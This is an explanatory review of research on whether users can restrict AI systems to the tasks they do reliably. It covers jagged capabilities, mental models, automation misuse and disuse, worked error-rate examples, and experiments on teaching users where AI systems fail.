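# Can users keep AI to the tasks it does well? Mental models of capability boundaries and the safety of task restriction

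## What confining an AI system to tasks it does well requires

Task scoping means restricting an AI system's use to tasks that its users, or the people responsible for it, think it does well. It is appealing as a safety strategy because it requires no change to the system itself. But when users do the restricting, its success depends on what they believe about the system and how they act on those beliefs.

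A shopkeeper might let a chatbot draft replies to customers and translate her suppliers' emails because it has done both well for months. She might still work out her sales tax herself because the chatbot once gave her a wrong total. She is guessing at the system's capability boundary, the line between tasks it does reliably enough for a given purpose and tasks it does not. Her guess is part of her mental model of the chatbot, her working beliefs about what it can do and when it will fail. On the account of trust in automation that Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) adopt, an accurate mental model lets an operator understand and predict a system's behaviour. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommend studying people's mental models by asking them to predict what an AI system will conclude.

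A user delegates when she lets a system's output stand, or lets the system act, without redoing the work herself. The shopkeeper does this when she acts on a translated email without checking it against the original. Overreliance is using a system's output where it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or avoiding it where it is right. She may do both in the same afternoon, if the translation gets a delivery date wrong and the chatbot she avoids for tax questions would now answer them correctly.

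### Jagged capabilities

Confining an AI system to tasks it does well is harder because AI capabilities are jagged, meaning that they differ sharply between tasks that people find similar in kind or difficulty. A person's abilities are more consistent. An accountant who can consolidate the books of six companies can also add up a restaurant bill, and nobody needs to check.

The word "jagged", as applied to AI, has two origins that are probably connected. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about an experiment with management consultants, used "jagged technological frontier" to describe how AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that look about as difficult. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy published *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post that used its title as a name for what he called the strange fact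 that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper, replied three minutes later to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across it. O'Toole (2026) describes the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired the post. Press accounts, such as one in The Indian Express in 2026, credit Karpathy alone.

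The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. Karpathy was describing the system, and he contrasted it with people, in whom many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. The consultants' paper was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). In it, Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the frontier by the effect of AI assistance, which improves people's performance on some tasks and worsens it on others within the same workflow. That frontier depends on the worker as well as the system, while the capability boundary, as defined above, depends only on the system and the purpose.

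In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) trace the unevenness of AI capabilities, now called jaggedness, back to Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that high-level reasoning took machines much less computation than low-level perception. They also propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the average score of a human population from the system's score, divide by that population's standard deviation, and clip extreme values, for example at plus or minus three. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, has an index of 0.91.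 Morris and colleagues offer these figures only to illustrate the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model.

The index measures how uneven a system's abilities are, not how good they are, so a system equally bad at everything scores zero, as does one equally good at everything. A single number also can't show where a system is weak. For that, a user needs the full profile. A profile built on psychologists' categories of cognition has ten to twenty headings, few enough to read, but a shopkeeper can learn little about how a system handles sales tax from a heading like "memory" or "reasoning". A profile built on occupational skills would use terms she knows, but the European Commission's catalogue lists about 14,000 skills.

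Economists have begun to account separately for the effort of finding an AI system's weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) assumes that users do not at first know where a system is reliable and where it fails, and that their productivity depends on whether they can find out as well as on the system's average quality. A system that is very good on average can therefore still be hard to use well.

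### Four conditions

Karpathy's post ends with practical advice, which is to use language models for what they are good at, watch for the jagged edges and keep a human in the loop. The first part of that is task scoping. For it to keep errors out, four things have to be true at the moment of delegation:

1. The user's beliefs about the system's strengths and limits are accurate.
2. The user can tell on which side of the boundary the task at hand lies.
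3. The boundary has not moved since the user learned it.
4. The user acts on the belief.

The first two are easy to confuse. The shopkeeper may know that her chatbot is weak at arithmetic and still ask it to plan a delivery round, which looks like a writing job but involves a lot of arithmetic. A software engineer who had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they recommended walking, The Indian Express reported. Few people would have expected that question to be difficult for a chatbot. Mollick wrote in 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog, that the leading systems of the time were unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to work out where they succeed and where they fail. If he is right, the people with most to gain from delegating are the worst placed to sort the tasks,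 because the people best able to sort them are those who could have done the work themselves.

The capability boundary may not stay the same even within one product, because it can differ between ways of using it. Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people would expect, one that gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Someone who had learned the limits of the typed version and then switched to voice would have had the wrong expectations through no fault of their own.

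Research on automation in cockpits and control rooms drew similar distinctions two decades ago, but about trust rather than belief. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, ask how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, whether it attaches to particular functions or to the whole system, and whether it follows changes in capability over time and between situations. They also separate belief from behaviour: beliefs shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, similarly describe three kinds of failure, of which better information about the system would correct only the second: people may not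 notice that they can choose between the machine and doing the job by hand, they may misjudge what each option is worth, or they may knowingly pick the worse one.

The older framework only partly applies to chatbots. Lee and See could describe trust in specific "subfunctions and modes" because an autopilot's designers had given it a finite number of them. A general-purpose chatbot takes any request its user can type, and nobody has a complete list of its functions to check a user's beliefs against.

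### A worked example

Restricting an AI system to the tasks it does well can prevent most of its errors if the user sorts the tasks accurately. Suppose a user has 100 tasks and does not catch the system's mistakes. The system is 98% accurate on 70 of the tasks and 50% accurate on the other 30. If the user delegates everything, the expected number of errors is 16.4, with 1.4 from the strong tasks and 15 from the weak ones. With perfect scoping, the user delegates only the 70 strong tasks and can expect 1.4 errors, a rate of 2%.

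A user who sorts each kind of task correctly only 80% of the time delegates 56 of the 70 strong tasks and 6 of the 30 weak ones. The system makes 4.12 errors on these 62 tasks, or 6.6%, and the user does 14 tasks by hand that the system would have done well. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of skill.

| Tasks sorted correctly | Tasks delegated | Errors | Error rate | Strong tasks forgone |
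|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting, all delegated | 100 | 16.4 | 16.4% | 0 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 50 | 8.2 | 16.4% | 35 |
| 80% | 62 | 4.12 | 6.6% | 14 |
| 90% | 66 | 2.76 | 4.2% | 7 |
| 95% | 68 | 2.08 | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 70 | 1.4 | 2.0% | 0 |

To keep errors under 3% of the tasks she delegates, the user has to sort about 95% of tasks correctly. If she sorts only 80% correctly, her error rate is more than three times what it would be with perfect sorting. Most of the errors come from weak tasks, since the six she delegates by mistake cause 3 of the 4.12 errors. Holding back a fifth of the strong tasks to be safe does not help, because she then has fewer successful results to offset the errors and must catch about 96% of the weak tasks to stay under 3%.

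To confine an AI system to tasks it does well, a user must know which tasks those are, notice when they change, and delegate only those tasks. If she starts with perfect knowledge but an update lowers the system's accuracy on ten of the strong tasks to 50% without her noticing, she still delegates 70 tasks, now with 6.2 errors, or 8.9%. If the system stays the same but she is in a hurry and delegates a third of the tasks she knows to be weak, she adds ten tasks and five errors, and the error rate is 8%.

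The 3% was an arbitrary choice, and the results depend heavily on it. A user who could accept errors in 10% of delegated tasks would need to sort only about 68% of tasks correctly. A user who could accept at most 1% could not reach that target through sorting, because the system fails on 2% of even its strong tasks. For that user, those 70 tasks are outside the capability boundary. Whether the system is competent at a task therefore depends on the stakes, and users can't determine what it is good at without considering what they need it for. A 98% success rate may be ample for first drafts of customer emails but unacceptable for medicine doses.

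Real tasks do not fall into two neat classes, and some errors do more harm than others. The example also makes sorting easier by assuming a wide gap in reliability between the tasks the system does well and those it does badly. When reliability declines gradually, tasks near the boundary are harder to sort, though each sorting mistake does less harm.

### Misuse and disuse

The example includes two kinds of loss, errors let through and good work forgone, and automation researchers named both long before chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underutilization. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on operators. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation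 system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

Experiments described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, suggest that whether people rely on automation too much (misuse) or too little (disuse) depends on the situation rather than on the type of person. Participants looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one study, they saw an automated aid's verdict before answering. They erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so misuse outweighed disuse, whether the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In similar studies, participants saw the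 aid's verdict only after answering, and at the end they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. The comparison is loose, since it sets slide-by-slide judgments in one study against a single choice in others. Still, the participants who had learned of the aid's better performance had the knowledge that task scoping requires, and most of them did not use it.

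People disagree about whether to rely on users to keep AI to the tasks it does well. Some think users can learn where a system fails, through practice and feedback, well enough to choose suitable tasks themselves. Others think users systematically misjudge AI because they expect it, like a person, to be good at an easy task if it is good at a harder one. Some want developers, employers and regulators to set the limits instead. Others think nobody needs to know the limits in advance, as long as people check the output or the system reliably reports how confident it is in each answer.

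## The view that users can learn where a system fails

Much of the case that users can learn a capability boundary rests on a game in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, decided whether objects on an imaginary factory's assembly line were defective. An AI system named Marvin made a recommendation about each object. Workers could accept it, which earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so expertise didn't help, and workers could earn well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

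If p is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting its recommendation earns 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. The workers therefore had to learn which objects Marvin was right about more than 80% of the time.

### Learning by trial and error

Each object had a few visible features, such as colour, shape and size, and Marvin's mistakes depended on them. In one game it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker in that game stopped accepting Marvin's answers about small red circles after an expensive mistake. She then lost money on small blue ones until she learned to avoid those too. After another mistake on a red one, she finally worked out that colour made no difference. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Other workers also improved with practice, and their average earnings moved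 closer to the best possible score.

Bansal and colleagues then varied how simple Marvin's weaknesses were to describe. Workers scored lower when it had two separate weaknesses, such as red squares and small circles, than when it had one. They also tended to score lower when the objects had more features. But when Marvin had a single weakness, adding a feature to the description of that weakness raised scores, because the mistakes became more specific.

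The effect of randomness depended on which objects Marvin got wrong. In some games, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the description, but right about all the others. Workers found this harder, and in many rounds of the 70% game when Marvin was right, fewer than half of them accepted its answer. Over time, though, the share who made the best choice rose to 100%. In another game, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of those that did not. Workers barely improved in that game, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game.

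The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Accepting Marvin's answer about a "safe" object earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed on those objects, but only 1 cent on average when Marvin failed on 15% of them. At that error rate, even a worker who had learned the pattern perfectly would have lost 16 cents on about one in seven of the answers she accepted, and each loss would have looked like evidence that she had the pattern wrong.

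The results may also overstate how well the average user learns where a system fails. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. Some of the workers they dropped may have tried to learn and failed.

If users learn predictable failures more easily, developers might do well to give up some accuracy for predictability. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) made a related argument mathematically in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They modelled a user who either accepts a system's recommendation or does the task herself. A correct decision adds 1 to her score and a mistake subtracts β. Doing the task herself subtracts λ for effort and gives the right answer with probability a. Her expected score is highest if she accepts whenever the system's chance of being right is at least a − λ/(1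 + β). If she never makes mistakes (a = 1), λ is 0.5 and β is 1, that threshold is 75%.

They then trained systems to maximise the expected payoff of this arrangement instead of accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a system that was 16.5 percentage points less accurate led to better decisions. On all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the payoff from actual decisions fell, even though the expected payoff usually rose. The experiments used a simulated user who knew exactly how far to trust the system. The most accurate system is therefore not always the best one to work with, but it is unclear how often developers could improve decisions by accepting lower accuracy.

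*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* also provides some evidence, from a less artificial game. In this large online study, players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. This is only a correlation, and players who are good at the game may also be good at judging partners.

### Teaching users the boundary

Users can get help finding where a system fails. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, paired people who had played 50 to 100 hours of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper they could turn on or off. They had deliberately made the helper perform badly in about a third of the waves of enemies. In certain situations it stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. One trigger was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines.

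After studying explanations of the helper's actions, players got better at choosing when to use it. Many also moved their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom-left corner, which prevented the failure. This goes beyond task scoping, because these players changed the task to suit the system. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations, but they do not report how large the gains were with explanations.

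An experimenter led the players through a tutorial, and they read explanations aloud and reflected on them several times. Even with this support, some decided the helper was terrible after a few failures, and others rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way. An earlier, more complicated version of the study had limited success because an hour was too short to teach people with no background in the subject everything the AI might do.

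Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a simpler method, showing people the system's track record next to the case at hand. They recruited 225 people, 25 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and the rest saw the answers plus a note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whenever a case belonged to a group on which the system did badly. Each person labelled 30 cases. The system was correct on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but only 2 of the 5 in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in the other.

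In two of the three tasks, participants who saw the notes were more accurate than those who worked alone. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and 0 to 16 for the birds. But they were not significantly more accurate overall than participants who saw the system's answers without the notes, so the experiment did not establish that the notes caused the gain. On the satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate, neither the answers nor the notes had a significant effect.

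The notes clearly helped with two species of woodpecker. People who saw only the system's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. The notes had no significant effect on the groups of hotel reviews where the system was weak. They could have helped there, because a review is either real or fake, so reversing the answers of a system that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the system. Much of the overall gain came from ordinary cases, where people relied on the system more once they knew that it mostly failed elsewhere.

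Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave users a short course on when to rely on an AI. To prepare the lessons, an algorithm searched cases with known answers for groups in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words, for example as a clear highway at night. Each lesson covered one group. The user tried an example and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then saw the group's description, the accuracy of people and of the AI on such cases, and advice to use or ignore the AI. At the end she repeated any lessons she had got wrong.

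They tested the course on two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. In some conditions, advice to use or ignore the AI also appeared on the screen during the test. The table gives the average accuracy in each condition.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
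| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after the course and with on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic-light task, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, which removed almost a quarter of the errors (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). A cut-down course, which grouped the cases differently and offered only practice and feedback, produced no significant gain. On-screen advice produced no significant gain either, with or without the course. On the exam questions, the course made no difference. Mozannar and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants, and because its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already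 warned participants when to doubt it. All participants had read a card about the AI's accuracy beforehand, so even those who didn't take the course knew something about its limits.

Users may need to be told where the boundary is. In an earlier study that Mozannar and colleagues recount, participants had to describe the AI's strong and weak areas themselves, and only 50% did so accurately. Those who succeeded then performed significantly better than the rest.

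In all these teaching studies, the researchers knew where the AI failed before the users did. Druce's team had planted the failures, Cabrera's had chosen which answers would be wrong, and Mozannar's had a large set of cases with known answers. An employer who wants to teach staff about a chatbot first has to find out where it fails.

Some systems may have no boundary that anybody can describe, unlike the StarCraft helper, whose failures followed rules that people had written. Druce and colleagues also trained an AI agent to play Amidar, an old video game, and it seemed to dodge enemies and collect points about as well as a person. When they made small changes, such as removing enemies or marking parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing them, so the researchers had no such rule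 to explain.

### Learning by everyday use

Mollick offers a practical version of the same view. In a September 2023 post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he pictured the jagged frontier as an invisible fortress wall, with the tasks that AI can do on the inside. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, wrote good sonnets but consistently failed to write a poem of exactly 50 words, because it processes text in chunks called tokens instead of words. He advised people to use AI for work enough that they begin to see which tasks fall inside the wall.

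He described two ways of working once it does. "Centaurs" practise task scoping, keeping the tasks they do best and giving the AI those it does well. "Cyborgs" pass pieces of a single task back and forth with the AI. For example, a writer might start a sentence and have the AI finish it. Cyborgs have to judge the capability boundary many times within one task, but they also see more of the system's work up close.

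Mollick's advice has an advantage over the courses because nobody has to map the boundary in advance. Users find out how the system does on their own tasks, which a published test may not cover. But the consultancy experiment his post reports does not test the advice, because it randomly assigned access to GPT-4 and did not compare people by how heavily they had used it.

His own example is also unusually easy to learn from, because anyone can count the words in a poem. A user who asks for contract summaries but never reads the contracts could do so a hundred times, and probably gain confidence in the system, without discovering that the summaries leave out the penalty clauses.

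### Stall Catchers

People can also miss a simple pattern of errors even when they get feedback. In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers help with Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and marking each vessel as flowing or stalled. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues gave 58 of the game's players a simulated AI assistant that was right 75% of the time. For one group, its errors were split evenly between calling stalled vessels flowing and calling flowing vessels stalled. For the second group, 90% of its errors were stalled vessels that it called flowing, and for the third, 90% were flowing vessels that it called stalled.

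The players watched 40 clips with the assistant and learned the correct answer after each one, then watched 40 more without feedback. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know, or weren't sure they knew, what types of errors the assistant was making. Of the 33 players whose assistant made one kind of error more often than the other and who answered a question about its errors, 21 said it made both kinds equally often, and only 9 picked the more common kind.

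The assistant that tended to miss stalls was right 11 out of 12 times when it called a vessel stalled, but only 19 out of 28 times when it called one flowing. A player who knew this pattern could have trusted "stalled" and double-checked "flowing". But the assistant sometimes got both answers wrong, and workers in Bansal's game had failed to cope with that kind of randomness. Players also had only ten errors to learn from in the forty clips with feedback, and they were busy judging the vessels themselves.

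Their accuracy still rose, from 66% without the assistant to 73% with it, slightly below what the assistant achieved alone. This counts against the idea that users must know a system's limits to benefit from it. Their skill at the task mattered more. The assistant was wrong in 25 of every 100 recommendations. The nine best players, who were 88% accurate without help, rejected about 20 of those 25, while the weakest players, who were hardly better than chance, rejected about 9. The best players could often recognise a wrong answer because they knew the right one. But although they were the best at spotting the assistant's errors, they were no more accurate on average with its help than without it.

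### Which real uses resemble the experiments

In the experiments that went well, the AI had a few consistent weaknesses that someone could describe. Users could usually recognise a risky case before relying on the system, or a note pointed it out. When they had to learn from experience, they quickly found out whether they had been right.

Some everyday tools come close to this. A camera system that checks one type of part for defects is much like Marvin if the factory leaves the system unchanged and somebody tells the inspector which defects it missed. With dictation software, a wrong word appears on the screen within seconds, so a user soon learns which names she has to type herself. Software that reads printed invoices may fail on handwriting or faint ink, but a clerk can see both before she relies on the software. Programming is a mixed case, because a programmer quickly finds out when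 code does not run but may not notice a security flaw for years.

General-purpose chatbots are less like the systems in the experiments, because they have many unrelated weaknesses and their developers replace the underlying models. Users, meanwhile, build up their picture of a system's competence over many interactions, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out. Little research has compared how people cope with different patterns of AI error, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, so it is hard to say how much these differences matter.

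Users can also find it easy to learn how well a chatbot does one task and hard to learn how well it does another. The shopkeeper reads its draft replies before she sends them, so she can learn a good deal about how well it writes to customers. If it mistranslates a delivery date, she notices a problem when the goods fail to arrive, but she may blame the supplier. If she let it work out her sales tax, she might not discover a wrong total until an audit. She could use it for tax every month without learning whether it did the job well, unless she or an accountant checked some of the totals.

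## The view that users misjudge AI because they judge it like a person

A user who has not seen an AI system attempt a task has to guess how well it will do from its performance on other tasks. This kind of guess usually works with people, because their abilities are fairly consistent. On this view, users make the same inferences about AI systems, whose abilities are uneven. They could therefore observe a system accurately and still misjudge what else it can do.

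In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people use one answer from a system to predict how it will do on other questions. They call this rule the human generalization function, and argue that a model's success in use depends on it as well as on what the model can do.

### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually measure a model f on a fixed set of questions. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the weight of that question in the test. The model's score is then:

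Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

In everyday use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), the share of question x among the questions that people give to model f:

Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

They illustrate the difference with two models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions: 40 on arithmetic, 30 on single-variable calculus and 30 on multivariable calculus. A user tries both models and correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic. But when she sees B solve a multivariable calculus problem, she assumes it can also do all the mathematics below that level.

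| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 100 questions | 40% | 70% |
| Questions the user delegates | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 30 |
| Share of delegated questions answered correctly | 100% | 70% |

B gets every question right that A does, and 30 more, but it is less accurate on the questions it receives. It gives the user 30 more right answers than A and 30 more wrong ones, so switching to B leaves her worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps her.

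Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model gets everything right that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, there is some way of choosing questions that makes the weaker model do better. But the proof does not establish that people choose questions in that way.

### What people infer from one answer

To find out, they ran a survey in which each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects such as law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles.

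In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates. They did not think, for example, that an answer about a television comedy had any bearing on arithmetic. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements in total. They trained BERT, a small language model, on these judgements to predict when people would revise an estimate. It did this fairly well, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways.

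BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one of its predictions, people would judge a model in a way that would be sensible for judging a student. Seeing the model answer a basic question about colour correctly would probably not change their minds about whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong would be more likely to.

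Judging a language model like a person can mislead people about what it can do. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly calculate a quantity in economics became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. The model also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match and then failed on an almost identical question.

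Vafa and colleagues used BERT's predictions to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who delegates whenever she thinks the model is more likely to be right than wrong. It also scored best for a user who delegates only when she is 90% sure the model is right. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

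The explanation is plausible, because a model that answers more questions correctly gives people more reason to expect success, including on the questions it will get wrong. But the evidence for the reversal is weak. The gap between the best and worst models is only 0.013, in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong, and having fewer wrong answers does not raise GPT-4's score. Nobody in the study delegated anything. Real users also usually see more than one answer before they decide what a system is good for.

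### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalise like this because they treat ability as a single scale, as examiners do. On this scale, a more able candidate does better on every question, and every candidate does worse on harder questions.

If that is true of the candidates, an examiner learns different things from easy and hard questions. Suppose strong candidates get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak candidates get 90% and 20%. The examiner first gives a candidate a 50% chance of being strong. A right answer to a hard question raises that chance to 75%, but a right answer to an easy question raises it only to 52%. A wrong answer to a hard question lowers it to 33%, and a wrong answer to an easy one lowers it to 9%.

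This reasoning goes wrong with AI if questions easy for people are not easy for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux call the mistake human projection. In their model, a person thinks a task's difficulty for AI is λ times its difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times its actual difficulty for AI. If λ is 0, she does not project, and if it is 1, she assumes that each task is exactly as hard for AI as it is for people.

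They tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed on about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a problem didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

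People still relied on difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's results. The 911 participants who made these predictions gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in human difficulty. Another 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their estimates fell roughly twice as steeply.

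Seeing one more result also changed their expectations as the examiner's reasoning predicts. Their expectations rose more after they saw ChatGPT solve a hard problem than after they saw it solve an easy one. They fell more after it failed on an easy problem than after it failed on a hard one, though this second difference was smaller.

### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under complete human projection, a firm's managers never settle on using AI for hard tasks and people for easy ones, or the reverse, even when that would be the most profitable choice. If the managers see AI do better than their staff at hard tasks, they conclude that it is more able and must be better at easy tasks too. If they see it do worse at easy tasks, they conclude that it must also be worse at hard ones.

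They then tested whether people would do better if an AI seemed less human. Participants chose between a person and an AI for each of 60 mathematics problems and saw after each choice whether the problem had been solved. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. For some participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers, while for others it was presented simply as a "black box".

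At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. With Morgan, 34% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% with the black box. With Morgan, 55% of participants made the best choice, compared with 73% with the black box. Participants expected less of the black box from the start, but this did not fully explain the difference in how many gave every problem to the AI.

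These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the number who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the number who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had not realised which problems people would find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

Even with Morgan, more than half of the second sample chose correctly, so most of them cannot have been projecting completely. They had colour-coded problems, immediate feedback and only two categories to learn, so the task was more like the assembly-line game in which workers learned Marvin's weaknesses than ordinary use of a chatbot. The mistake also lowered the expected score only slightly. Someone who gave the AI all 20 problems could expect 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 for the best choice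 and 10.1 for using only people.

### Strange mistakes

Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData that matches each question to a collection of answers people have checked. Its advice is usually good, but it sometimes misunderstands the question and gives a sound answer to a different one.

They showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. Half the participants saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on baby food in response to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

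Trust fell 75% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. This difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about six people versus fifteen.

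A strange mistake by a human adviser would be a good reason to find another. Dewey's strange mistakes revealed much less about the rest of its advice, because it chose answers by a measure of similarity that differs from a person's. The shopkeeper might likewise give up on her chatbot after one absurd translation, although it translates most of her suppliers' emails well.

For someone who knows almost nothing about a system, what people find hard may be better than nothing as a guide, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projecting from it is irrational. Learning about each task separately would avoid the error but take much longer. The better approach depends on how closely the system's difficulties resemble a person's.

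### Predicting what an AI will choose

Some tasks have no right answer. If the shopkeeper asks an AI agent to order stock for Christmas, the best order depends partly on how much risk she is willing to take. To delegate sensibly, she has to know how cautious the agent will be.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's choice.

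Individual participants also expected the AI to choose much as they would. He and colleagues call this self-projection, to distinguish it from the belief that AI chooses like people in general. Participants projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly, but they predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than the AI's. Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict its choices any better.

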